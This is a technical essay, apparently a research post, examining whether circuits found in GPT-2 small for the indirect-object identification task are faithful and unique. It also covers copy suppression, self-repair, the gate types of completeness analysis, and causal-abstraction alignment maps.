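| Head 10.7 to output | 99.8% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

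As the paper says, no single edge is indispensable, but it doesn't explain why accuracy collapses when a second edge is removed. This pattern is strange for a chain, because removing any one link already stops the chain from carrying information to the output, so removing another can't disrupt it further.

After the edge from head 10.7 to the output is removed, accuracy is still 99.8%, and the head can affect the answer only through the MLP block of its own layer and through layer 11. Cutting one contribution to its value input should then have little effect, but accuracy falls to 31.6%. Something other than the loss of the three-edge route causes this fall. The result is also well below the 50% that guessing would give, so the damaged model must score the repeated name higher on about two thirds of the prompts. Someone should repeat this experiment and record the logit differences as well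 as the accuracy before anyone relies much on the result.

These three edges may also be why the circuits pass the completeness test. All 20 circuits contain them, so removing any of the circuits removes them too, and according to the table, that alone is enough to stop the model from doing IOI. The test therefore gives little evidence about the other 900 or so edges.

Chen and colleagues also argue that the three edges matter only because IOI mixes two kinds of sentence. In one, the repeated name comes first, as in "Brian and Justin had a long argument. Afterwards Brian said to". In the other, it comes second, as in "Jason and Dustin found a necklace at the office. Dustin gave it to". They used DiscoGP to search for a circuit for each order separately, prohibiting the three edges, and found accurate circuits with less than 3.5% of the edges.

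However, splitting the task this way makes it easier. The answer is always the second name in sentences of the first kind and the first name in sentences of the second kind. A circuit tested on only one kind can succeed by copying the name in a fixed position, without detecting that any name is repeated. It has to use the repetition only when the two kinds are mixed. So these circuits show that GPT-2 can do two simpler tasks without the three edges, but on the full task the search still failed without them.

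### What head 10.7 does alone

Wang and colleagues had already classed head 10.7 as one of the heads that make the right answer less likely. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied this head on ordinary web text and found that it mainly prevents repetition. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that word's logit. In "All's fair in love and", for example, it makes the model less likely to say "love" again. They estimate that this accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect.

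They read part of this directly from the weights. They passed each token in GPT-2's vocabulary through MLP 0 and the value weights of head 10.7, which is the route the three-edge circuit uses, and calculated the effect on the output. For 84.7% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that the head lowered most.

From these facts we can work out how the circuit probably gets IOI right. Neither paper reports the following account, so it is an inference. With its query and key inputs set to zero, the head's queries and keys are the same constants at every position. Every token therefore gets the same attention score, and the head simply averages over all of them. Suppose that attending fully to a name $w$ would lower its logit by $c_w$, and ignore any effect on other names. In a prompt of $T$ tokens that mentions John twice and Mary once,

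$$\text{logit(Mary)} - \text{logit(John)} \approx \frac{2c_{\text{John}} - c_{\text{Mary}}}{T}.$$

If the head suppresses both names about equally, the difference is positive and the circuit predicts Mary. It would then be choosing the name with fewer mentions. The circuit would fail on a prompt when the head suppresses the correct name more than twice as strongly as the repeated one, which could account for some of the 13% of prompts it gets wrong.

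This account explains why the search for a small IOI circuit found a suppressing head instead of a name mover, even though name movers copy the right answer. A head that copied names while attending to everything would raise John twice and Mary once, which would favor the wrong name. To avoid this, a copying head needs query and key edges to direct its attention. A suppressing head can work without those edges, and the same method works for both name orders, as the mixed task requires.

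In the intact model, head 10.7 has its query and key inputs, and the name movers have already predicted Mary by the time it runs, so it attends to Mary and lowers her logit. McDougall and colleagues report that the name movers entirely control what the suppressing heads do on IOI. The same weights therefore work against the right answer in the intact model but support it in the three-edge circuit. This fits the removal table, in which GPT-2 loses almost nothing when the head's edge to the output is removed. It doesn't explain the collapse after a second removal, and neither does any other account of the chain.

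This inference is easy to test. If it is right, the head's attention inside the circuit should be uniform. Shuffling the words of the prompt should barely change the circuit's choice, because an average doesn't depend on word order, though position embeddings, which encode each token's position, still reach MLP 0 and could make a small difference. Adding a second mention of Mary should remove most of the circuit's preference. Chen and colleagues report none of these checks.

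If this is right, the three-edge circuit reflects something real about GPT-2's weights but poorly describes how GPT-2 does IOI. The larger circuits may differ, because with a thousand edges they can include queries and keys. But all 20 contain this route, and we can't tell from accuracy alone how much they use it in the same way.

### Finding a circuit or building one

A learned mask can change what the remaining components do, and the search favors any change that improves the score. So the masked model could perform a computation that the full model never does.

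A 2026 post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, tests the pruning method of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which learns masks for tasks where the model must choose between two completions. In one task, the model had to choose "she" after "when Rita" and an action, or "he" if the name was male. The post then replaced these answers with absurd ones, "is" for male names and "when" for female names. No language model has a mechanism for this, but the search still found a circuit with more than 95% accuracy. It used about 30 nodes, compared with about ten for the ordinary task.

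The difference in size is somewhat reassuring, since computations the model really performs seem to need fewer parts. But a researcher with only the 30-node circuit and its score would have no reason to doubt the circuit.

In the circuit for the ordinary pronoun task, the post describes a head that does something very close to what head 10.7 probably does. In the full model, this head attended strongly to the name. In the circuit, it had lost its query and key nodes and attended equally to every token. It still worked because the search had kept only value nodes that respond to names and almost nothing else. Other nodes changed what they responded to. One responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the circuit, and another distinguished questions from statements only in the circuit.

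The random seed also affected which circuit the search found. In a simplified IOI task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The search used only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The post ran the search 100 times and kept the 77 circuits with a low loss. On sentences with two people of the same gender, where this shortcut always fails, many of the circuits gave the right word almost no probability, while the full model gave it 81% on average. Circuits that did about equally well on the original sentences thus behaved in opposite ways on new ones, and many of them could not have been what the model was using.

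*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a related failure in a different tool, the cross-layer transcoder, which is a trained model that researchers use to trace how a language model reaches an answer. In a small Boolean network whose real computation was known, cross-layer transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same outputs. The three-edge IOI circuit would be a similar shortcut if it uses a simple average instead of detecting the repeated name and moving the other name.

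None of this proves that DiscoGP's circuits are artefacts. The post studied small models with mostly zero weights and pruned nodes, while Chen and colleagues pruned edges in GPT-2. But their experiments lack a control to show how much the mask can do by itself. They don't train masks on a randomised GPT-2 or on an absurd version of IOI, though they do compare their overlaps with chance. The post cites earlier work in which similar masks performed well on vision tasks in networks with random weights.

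Either control would be straightforward. If 1,000 edges of a random network could reach 100% on IOI, we would learn little about GPT-2 from finding two such circuits in it. If the random network needed far more edges or never reached 100%, the trained weights must be contributing something. One reader of the post objected that success on random weights wouldn't make circuits in trained networks uninformative, just as finding a usable screw among random scraps of metal wouldn't mean that real screws have no purpose. That's fair, but if random networks also contain circuits that do the task, we would need evidence beyond a circuit's success to think that the trained network uses it.

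Two-way accuracy makes it easier for a mask to succeed because it measures only whether the right name scores higher than the wrong one, by any margin. Yu and colleagues prefer it to KL divergence over the whole vocabulary because a circuit for one task shouldn't be penalized for failing at others. But if the account of head 10.7 is right, the three-edge circuit lowers the logits of both names. It would rank Mary above John but many unrelated words above both, so it wouldn't complete the sentence with either name.

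Layer normalisation, which rescales the activations before the final output, also helps small circuits. In the post's experiments, pruning made the activations much smaller, so the final rescaling magnified the remaining signal. With the scale fixed at the full model's values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

A stricter metric would probably eliminate the three-edge circuit, but it wouldn't show whether the computation left after masking was already in the model or was created by the mask. The metric for the absurd pronoun task already used the probabilities of all words, and the circuit still predicted "is" and "when".

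## Why would one model contain many sufficient circuits?

Even if a learned mask creates some of these circuits, there are reasons to expect a trained model to contain several. It may have spare components that can do the same job as others. Its components may also combine in ways that let one replace another. Finally, a large graph has so many subsets that some may match the full model's answers by coincidence.

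### Heads and layers that take over

The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are the best-known spare components. Wang and colleagues found them by knocking out the main name movers and picking the eight heads that then had the most direct influence on the answer. The eight are not exact duplicates of the main ones, since only four behaved much like name movers before the knockout. Of the other four, two copied both names equally, one favored the first mention of the repeated name, and one seemed to copy the subject of a clause.

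Wang and colleagues guessed that this redundancy comes from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network, so the model learns to work without them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports similar behaviour in a DeepMind model trained without dropout, a seven-billion-parameter member of the Chinchilla family. A model can therefore develop backups without dropout, though dropout may still contribute to them in GPT-2.

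"The Hydra Effect" compares two measures of a layer's importance. The *direct effect* is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the predicted word, with everything else held fixed. The *total effect* is how much that logit falls when the experimenter ablates the layer and lets later layers respond. If later layers did nothing to compensate, the total effect would be at least as large as the direct effect. The total effect was usually smaller on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking for Honus Wagner's sport.

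In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. This is called the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading word, also lowered it less when the ablated layer was no longer raising it. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. By layer 23 of 32, nearly all the compensation came from the MLP layers.

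The 70% figure therefore overstates how much redundancy the model has, because it includes the effect of MLP layers that merely suppress the answer less. Unlike an attention layer that takes over a job, these MLP layers don't provide an alternative route to the answer.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, narrowed the test to single attention heads and widened it to ordinary text. They define self-repair as

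$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right word's logit after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Researchers have found self-repair in many later heads across several model families. The repair was usually partial, and it varied so much between words that the average is a poor guide to any one case. Sometimes the model did better with a head removed.

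Some of the self-repair came from the final layer normalisation rather than from spare components. Removing a head's output usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the normalisation magnifies whatever is left, including other components' support for the right word. Rushing and Nanda saw this in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where no later component could have responded. As a rough guide, they attribute roughly 30% to this rescaling, but they describe the figure sometimes as a share of the head's direct effect and sometimes as a share of the self-repair.

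A few neurons in the last MLP layer often did much of the remaining repair, again mostly by suppressing the answer less. These neurons differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the words where repair was strongest, so a search for a single backup circuit that covers all these words would probably fail.

### Backups and parallel routes

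A backup starts working only after damage, while parallel routes both work in the normal run. McGrath and colleagues give a formula for a backup:

$$y = x + f(x, u), \qquad f(x,u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $u$ is the input. In a normal run, $x$ copies $u$ and $f$ contributes nothing. If we set $x$ to zero, $f$ supplies $u$ instead, and if we remove $f$, $x$ still supplies it. The output is $u$ in both cases, so $x$ and $f$ are each sufficient circuits.

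In the network with two copies and an OR, both copies carry the signal all the time, whereas a backup contributes nothing until the main component is disabled. A faithfulness test can't distinguish that network from one with a backup, because the test disables everything outside the circuit and so activates any backup inside it. Measuring each part's contribution in the undamaged model does distinguish them.

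The same head can be a backup on one task and a regular component on another. Rushing and Nanda report that GPT-2's backup name movers move names on more general text. When they gave these heads the residual stream that the main name movers read, the backup heads moved names on IOI too. One explanation is that both groups respond to a signal that a name is needed, and the earlier group usually removes that signal when it moves the name. Rushing and Nanda call the broader idea the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a provisional answer that each layer refines. They also mention evidence against it. For example, heads that detect earlier occurrences of a pattern don't seem to have such backups.

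Chen and colleagues argue that the low-overlap circuits they found are parallel routes rather than backups. But GPT-2 fails at IOI when they remove either circuit, which we would not expect if the circuits were parallel routes or backups.

### AND, OR and sums

Redundancy is one example of a more general point, that the importance of an edge depends on which other edges are present. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* sorts these dependencies into three types, according to how a component combines the edges that feed it:

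- In an *AND gate*, the component needs all its inputs, so losing one is as bad as losing them all.
- In an *OR gate*, any one input is enough, so the component stops working only when it has lost every one.
- In an *ADDER gate*, each input adds its own share, so each loss reduces the effect a little more.

Most searches begin with a clean run and corrupt one edge at a time, which the paper calls *noising*. *Denoising* begins with a corrupted run and restores one edge at a time. The two directions detect different gates:

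| Gate | Corrupt one input of a clean run | Restore one input of a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Output changes | No change |
| OR | No change | Output changes |
| ADDER | Output changes in part | Output changes in part |

The paper labels an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do.

It also works out which edges a circuit needs. A minimal faithful circuit contains every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate. If the OR gates have $n_1, n_2, \dots$ inputs, there are $n_1 \times n_2 \times \cdots$ such circuits, so three OR gates with four inputs each give 64. A circuit is complete if the model fails when the circuit is removed. Removing one input disables an AND gate, so a minimal complete circuit needs only one edge from each AND gate. A circuit that must be both faithful and complete has to include every edge of every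 gate, so only one circuit qualifies.

That result holds only if the three types cover every case, but a component that responds when at least two of its three inputs $A$, $B$ and $C$ are present fits none of them. Corrupting any one input in a clean run leaves two, so the component still responds. Restoring any one input in a corrupted run gives only one, so it still doesn't respond. A method that scores each edge separately would therefore miss all three in both directions. A greedy search that tests $A$, then $B$, then $C$ would drop $A$ and keep $B$ and $C$ in either direction, so the labelling rule would classify $B$ and $C$ as additive.

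Chen and colleagues' three-edge circuit shows a similar pattern, since GPT-2 lost almost no accuracy until they removed a second edge. These edges lie along a chain rather than feeding one component, so they don't form a gate. But testing each edge by removing it alone from the full model would make all three seem unnecessary.

### How much OR gates explain in GPT-2

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness* tested its scheme on GPT-2 small with IOI, Greater-Than and a pronoun-agreement task, in which "Many girls insulted" should continue with "themselves" rather than "herself". After labelling the edges, it removed one or two at a time from the same component. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, removing a single OR edge did little, and removing two ADDER edges did much more than removing one. The OR result is weaker evidence than the other two because it follows partly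 from the labelling method, which labels an edge OR only if noising did not select it.

The labels also match the known functions of the IOI heads. In ACDC's circuit, the inputs to an OR gate came almost entirely from heads with the same function, while AND gates tended to combine heads with different functions. We would expect this if OR gates connect interchangeable copies.

Searching in both directions made the circuits more complete at the same size, with about the same faithfulness. It also made them more stable across random seeds. With 30 seeds per search, searching both ways reduced the average number of edges that differed between pairs of 500-edge IOI circuits by about 15 with ACDC and 45 with Edge Pruning.

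For comparison, the least similar pair of Edge Pruning circuits that Chen and colleagues found with the KL objective had an overlap of 0.34. If each circuit had 500 edges, about 490 edges would be in one circuit but not the other. This comparison is rough because it sets an extreme pair from one study beside an average from another, but it suggests that missing OR edges account for only a small part of the variation between seeds.

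The scheme also doesn't give a reliable count of the OR gates in GPT-2, because the mix of edge types depends on the search method. Greedy searches found nearly equal numbers of the three types, while learned masks found far more ADDER edges. If one direction returns a larger circuit than the other, some ADDER edges will get the wrong label, so the paper keeps the two circuits the same size. The labels also depend on the prompts, because swapping an OR gate's clean and corrupted values makes it behave like an AND gate under noising.

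### More circuits than distinguishable outputs

Chen and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't require the model to have redundant components. If a model has far more possible circuits than distinguishable outputs, some circuits must give nearly the same output. They try to use this to prove that different circuits can be equally faithful.

**Adding up the edges.** Take $N$ prompts and record $m$ logits on each, which gives $D = Nm$ numbers. Each edge $e$ gets a list $s_e$ of $D$ numbers, estimating how much keeping that edge changes each logit. The proof assumes that these contributions simply add up:

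$$Z^C = Z + \sum_{e \in C} s_e + R_C,$$

where $Z^C$ lists the circuit's logits, $Z$ lists the full model's, and $R_C$ is an error that never exceeds a small number $\eta$. As written, this counts the kept edges twice, because $Z$ already includes them. Starting from the logits of an empty circuit would fix it. The slip doesn't affect comparisons between two circuits, since the starting point cancels out.

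**Rounding to a grid.** Suppose no edge changes any logit by more than $B$. A circuit with $s$ edges then has a total contribution between $-sB$ and $sB$ for each logit. Round each total to the nearest multiple of $\delta$. The number of possible rounded lists is at most

$$K = \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^D.$$

A graph with $E$ edges has $\binom{E}{s}$ circuits of size $s$. If that exceeds $K$, the number of possible rounded lists of logit contributions, then by the pigeonhole principle at least two circuits must round to the same list, so their contributions differ by at most $\delta$ on every logit.

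Suppose the full model's top answer always leads the runner-up by a decision margin of at least $\gamma$. Any circuit whose logits all differ from the full model's by less than $\gamma/2$ gives the same top answers, so it has the same accuracy.

**Low overlap.** Two circuits that round to the same list could still share nearly all their edges. For an overlap limit $\tau$, the proof counts the circuits that overlap with a given one by more than $\tau$ and calls that number $V_\tau$. If

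$$\frac{\binom{E}{s}}{K} > 1 + V_\tau,$$

then at least one rounded list belongs to so many circuits that they can't all overlap that much. Two of them must have an overlap of $\tau$ or less.

### Agreeing with each other and agreeing with the model

The pigeonhole step shows that two circuits agree with each other, which doesn't make either of them faithful. Two circuits that always predict "the" would also agree. The proof's later claim that each circuit's logits are within $\delta + \eta$ of the full model's doesn't follow from the earlier steps.

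The closeness seems to come from Assumption A.2, which requires the logits of any pruned circuit to stay within $\delta$ of the full model's, with $\delta$ less than $\gamma/2$. If this were true of every circuit, every circuit would be faithful and there would be nothing left to prove.

Not every circuit on IOI can be within half the margin of the full model. In the proof's version of the graph, an empty circuit still passes the embedding of the last word straight to the output, so it gives identical logits for "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the same sentence with Mary giving the drink. The full model gives a different name the higher logit in each, so the empty circuit can't be within half the margin of the model on both.

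If the assumption covers only some circuits, the proof has to show that the two colliding circuits are among them, and it doesn't. To repair it, Chen and colleagues would need to show that many circuits produce logits close to the full model's in particular, which counting all circuits together can't establish.

The theorem proves less than the discussion around it suggests. It assumes that two sets of edges with little overlap make matching contributions, and the counting argument is meant to supply such a pair. The theorem itself proves only that two different circuits have the same accuracy as the model if both stay close enough to it.

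### The numbers for GPT-2 small

The counting condition can still show when two circuits must agree. The following calculation applies the paper's condition to GPT-2 small but does not appear in the paper.

The proof counts one edge for each head and MLP block, so GPT-2 small has $12 \times 13 = 156$ edges. There are about $5.8 \times 10^{45}$ possible circuits that keep 78 of these edges, more than for any other circuit size. If $B = \delta$, no single edge can move a logit by more than the grid spacing, so each logit has at most 157 rounded values. Since $157^{20}$ is about $8 \times 10^{43}$ and $157^{21}$ is about $1.3 \times 10^{46}$, the condition holds for 20 output numbers and fails for 21. Twenty numbers are enough for two logits on each of ten prompts, but not for all 50,257 logits in GPT-2's vocabulary on even one prompt.

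In this graph, the condition fails for any overlap limit below one third, even for a single output number. Two random sets of 78 edges share 39 on average, which is one third of the 117 distinct edges they contain. With a lower limit, more than half of all circuits overlap too much with a given one.

The experiments used the finer graph, which has 32,491 edges between components. For each graph, the table gives the most output numbers for which the condition holds, again with $B = \delta$. The finer graph's circuits have 1,158 edges, the same number as one of the two IOI circuits that overlap by 4.1%.

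| Edges in the graph | Edges kept | Any two circuits | Overlap of 10% or less | Overlap of 4.1% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 156 | 78 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 32,491 | 1,158 | 644 | 26 | 3 |

If contributions are additive, the finer graph therefore guarantees that some pair of circuits agrees on two logits for each of 322 prompts. If the pair must differ as much as the one Chen and colleagues found, the guarantee covers only one prompt.

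Setting $B$ equal to $\delta$ probably makes the limits too high, because an important head can probably move a logit by much more than the tolerance. If an edge can move a logit by ten times $\delta$, the limits fall from 20 and 644 to 14 and 496.

In another respect, the calculation is too strict, because it treats every output number as independent. An edge that favors Mary over John probably also favors Alice over Bob in the same kind of sentence, so hundreds of prompts may impose only a few separate constraints. Far more circuits would then agree than the condition guarantees, so low-overlap circuits need not be rare even when the condition fails.

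The assumption that contributions add up is harder to defend. It treats every component as an ADDER gate and relies on effects estimated near the full model, while a 1,158-edge circuit sets about 96% of the edges to zero. The finer graph has enough edges to make the counting argument strong, but it also makes this assumption less plausible. An edge into a head is useless if the circuit leaves out every edge from that head, so the value of one edge depends on which others are included.

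The argument suggests that stricter tests should leave fewer ties, because each additional output number multiplies the possible outputs without adding any circuits. This fits the finding that Edge Pruning circuits overlapped more when the search had to match the full distribution of next words. Very small circuits should also tie less often because there are fewer of them, which fits the single sufficient pair of heads that He and colleagues found in each of five GPT-2-style models.

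## Can one network be matched to several different algorithms?

Even if a model had only one circuit for a task, researchers would still have to find out which algorithm that circuit runs. In the small XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect mappings for just two candidate algorithms. Those mappings matched each algorithm's variables to whole neurons. Researchers who study language models usually let a variable spread across many neurons, which allows far more mappings.

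### Causal abstraction

The theory behind these mappings is *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if intervening on the algorithm's variables always has the same effect as intervening on the matching activations. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, write the condition as

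$$\tau\big(\mathcal{L}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, and $I \leftarrow i$ sets the activations $I$ to the values $i$. The alignment map $\tau$ translates from network to algorithm. On the left, we intervene in the network and translate the result. On the right, we translate the input and the intervention, then run the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how often this condition holds for swaps between inputs.

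Their example is a network that computes AND. It has inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ and two hidden neurons,

$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2 \sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ,$$

and it answers "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| 0 | 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | false |
| 1 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 | false |
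| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |

The candidate algorithm stores the first input in a variable $V_1$ and the second in $V_2$, then returns $V_1$ AND $V_2$. Suppose we match $V_1$ to $h_1$ and $V_2$ to $h_2$. We run the algorithm and the network on (0, 1), then replace $V_1$ and $h_1$ with their values on (1, 1). In the algorithm, $V_1$ becomes true and $V_2$ is already true, so the answer changes to true. In the network, $h_1$ becomes 0.60 and $h_2$ stays at 0.94. The sum is 1.54, so the answer is still false and the match fails.

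The inputs are still there, but the first layer has rotated them by 20 degrees. If we rotate the hidden activations back, we get two new coordinates,

$$y_1 = h_1\cos 20^\circ + h_2\sin 20^\circ = x_1, \qquad y_2 = -h_1\sin 20^\circ + h_2\cos 20^\circ = x_2.$$

Now we match $V_1$ to $y_1$ and repeat the swap. The coordinates change from (0, 1) to (1, 1). Rotating them forward again gives $h_1 = 0.60$ and $h_2 = 1.28$, so the network answers true, as the algorithm does. The network also matches the algorithm on every other swap.

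The unrotated match nearly passes. Of the 16 ways to pair two inputs, only the swap of $h_1$ above fails, which gives an IIA of 94%. A researcher who accepted anything above 90% would have accepted this match.

### Learning the rotation

In a language model, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns it:

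1. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and record the activations at one chosen place.
2. Multiply both sets of activations by a rotation matrix $R$.
3. Replace some of the base's coordinates with the source's.
4. Rotate the result back with $R^{-1}$ and let the network finish its run.
5. Compare the answer with the algorithm's answer after the same swap, and adjust $R$ by gradient descent to reduce the error.

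The network's weights do not change. The researcher chooses how many coordinates each variable gets, although a later version of DAS in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this number too. The remaining coordinates hold information that the algorithm ignores. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls these coordinates the causally irrelevant subspace.

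Geiger and colleagues trained a network to decide whether $(w = x) = (y = z)$, which is true when both pairs match or neither does. DAS found an alignment with 100% IIA for an algorithm that first computes whether $w = x$ and whether $y = z$, then compares the results.

Geiger and colleagues also reached 100% on a language task. The model read two sentences that differed in one word, such as "dog" and "mammal", and classified whether the first sentence implied the second. The algorithm had one variable for whether the first word implies the second. Geiger and colleagues found that the activations matched to this variable could be split into one representation for each word. A swap that copies both words also copies the relation between them, even if the network has not computed that relation yet. The network could therefore have scored 100% whether it had already computed the relation or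 had only stored the words. In the network that compared pairs, they could not split the variables in this way.

### Any network, any algorithm

A rotation is a fairly simple map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function. They proved that a perfect map then exists between any network and any algorithm, under five assumptions:

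1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables a place.
5. The network solves the task.

None of these is very demanding. The second almost certainly holds for a randomly initialised transformer if we ignore rounding errors. The third can fail in theory when a model has a large vocabulary, but in practice language models seem able to produce every word.

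A lookup table shows why the result is plausible. Suppose an algorithm has one intermediate variable and every prompt has a number. The map turns the activations for prompt 3 into the pair (3, 3), where the first entry stands for the variable and the second for everything else. If we swap in the variable from prompt 7, we get (7, 3). No ordinary prompt produces this pair, so we can choose which activations the map translates it back into. We look up the algorithm's answer for this swap and choose activations that make the network give it.

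This map has perfect IIA, but the answers come from the table. The second assumption means each prompt can be identified from its activations, and the third guarantees that suitable activations exist. The fifth is needed for runs without a swap, where applying the map and then its inverse changes nothing, so the network gives its own answer.

Sutter and colleagues call the result a form of extreme overfitting. They prove that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples. They ran experiments to test whether gradient descent finds such maps.

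### More powerful maps and untrained models

The experiments compared three kinds of map. The *identity map* matches variables to whole neurons. The *linear map* is a rotation, as in DAS, and may include a reflection. The *non-linear map* is a separate neural network that can be run backward, and adding layers to it makes the map more powerful.

They first repeated the pair-comparison task with a three-layer network. With linear maps, the IIA of the algorithm that computes both equalities dropped sharply in the third layer. This might suggest that the network represents both equalities in its early layers and then merges them into an answer. But that conclusion depends on the choice of map, because with non-linear maps IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the most powerful map reached an IIA of more than 80%.

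For one algorithm, IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map. This algorithm copies the first item into a variable and then computes the answer in a single step. The theorem implies that a perfect map exists here too, and further experiments suggested that the non-linear map was too small to match it.

They then turned to IOI, using Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the repeated name came first or second, and they intervened in the middle layer. The results for the largest model depended on the map:

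| Alignment map | IIA during training |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, 8 layers | Nearly perfect throughout, including before training |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | Often high, but with a clear dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Linear | Close to perfect only once training is complete |

This model starts to learn IOI around step 3,000, so the 8-layer map matched the algorithm to a model that could not yet do the task. With non-linear maps, untrained models of every size reached 100%. The algorithm could also be aligned with the two smallest models, which never learn IOI, though less accurately after training than before.

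An untrained model has no method for IOI, so these scores must reflect what the map learned. The maps also worked on test sentences they had not seen, so they were not pure lookup tables. But IIA was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. A test on new names would therefore have ruled out these maps, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require one.

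### Why linear maps need a justification

If only linear maps are allowed, the theorem no longer applies and a high IIA becomes informative again. But the result then depends on an assumption about how the network stores information. Most researchers assume the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that a network stores each concept along particular directions in its activations.

The AND network fails to implement the algorithm when tested with whole neurons but succeeds when rotations are allowed. Geiger and colleagues call the failure spurious because the choice of axes was arbitrary. The same argument could justify curved coordinates, and then nearly every algorithm would match the network. A researcher who allows rotations but not curved coordinates therefore needs a reason to think that the network uses straight directions.

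The architecture gives a partial reason to prefer linear maps. Attention heads and MLP blocks begin by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, so they can immediately read a variable stored along a direction. But an MLP can also decode information stored in other ways. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, $s$ and $t$, each either 1 or −1, and the next layer multiplies them. No rotation gives a coordinate that we can swap to change the product correctly, but a non-linear map can, by using $st$ as one coordinate and $s$ as the other. Both descriptions fit all of the network's answers, but with linear maps we would say that the network has not computed the product yet, and with non-linear maps that it already has.

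Sutter and colleagues cite recent evidence that models store some concepts non-linearly, so a linear map could miss a variable that the model uses. On IOI, linear IIA followed the model's accuracy more closely than non-linear IIA did. They find this intuitively encouraging but say they cannot turn the intuition into an argument. In some cases linear IIA was higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can partly learn the task itself.

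Researchers had the same problem with *probes*, small models trained to read a concept from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn the concept itself instead of finding it in the network. Researchers proposed checking how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels and measuring how complex it has to be to succeed. According to Sutter and colleagues, that debate was never resolved. They recommend using linear maps when there is reason to think the relevant features are linear, and otherwise studying how accuracy changes with the map's complexity.

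### Waking a dormant pathway

Restricting the map to a single direction doesn't remove the problem either. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along one direction can change a model's answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

Their smallest example has three hidden units and simply returns its input:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad \text{output} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

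The first unit varies with the input, but no later unit uses it, so it is *disconnected*. The second can change the output but is always 0, so it is *dormant*. The third carries the signal.

Suppose we patch along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, with a base input of 1 and a source input of 5. The sum $h_1 + h_2$ is 1 on the base and 5 on the source. The patch must raise the sum by 4 while moving only along this direction, so it adds 2 to each unit. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Patching $h_3$ gives the same output, but this patch leaves $h_3$ unchanged. The difference between the inputs comes from the disconnected unit, $h_1$, and reaches the output through the dormant unit, $h_2$.

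Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 small on IOI. They used DAS to find a direction that encodes which name comes first, once in the MLP block of layer 8 and once in the residual stream after that layer. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP block contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues measured each patch by how much of the logit difference it removed. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average, and above that the wrong name has the higher one. They tested the patches on sentences with new names, places and wording.

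| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Patches that led to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole block slightly helped the model, yet patching one direction within it removed nearly half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared without the part of the direction that later layers cannot read. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect. (No part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything later, so in this case they kept only what the main name movers' queries can read.)

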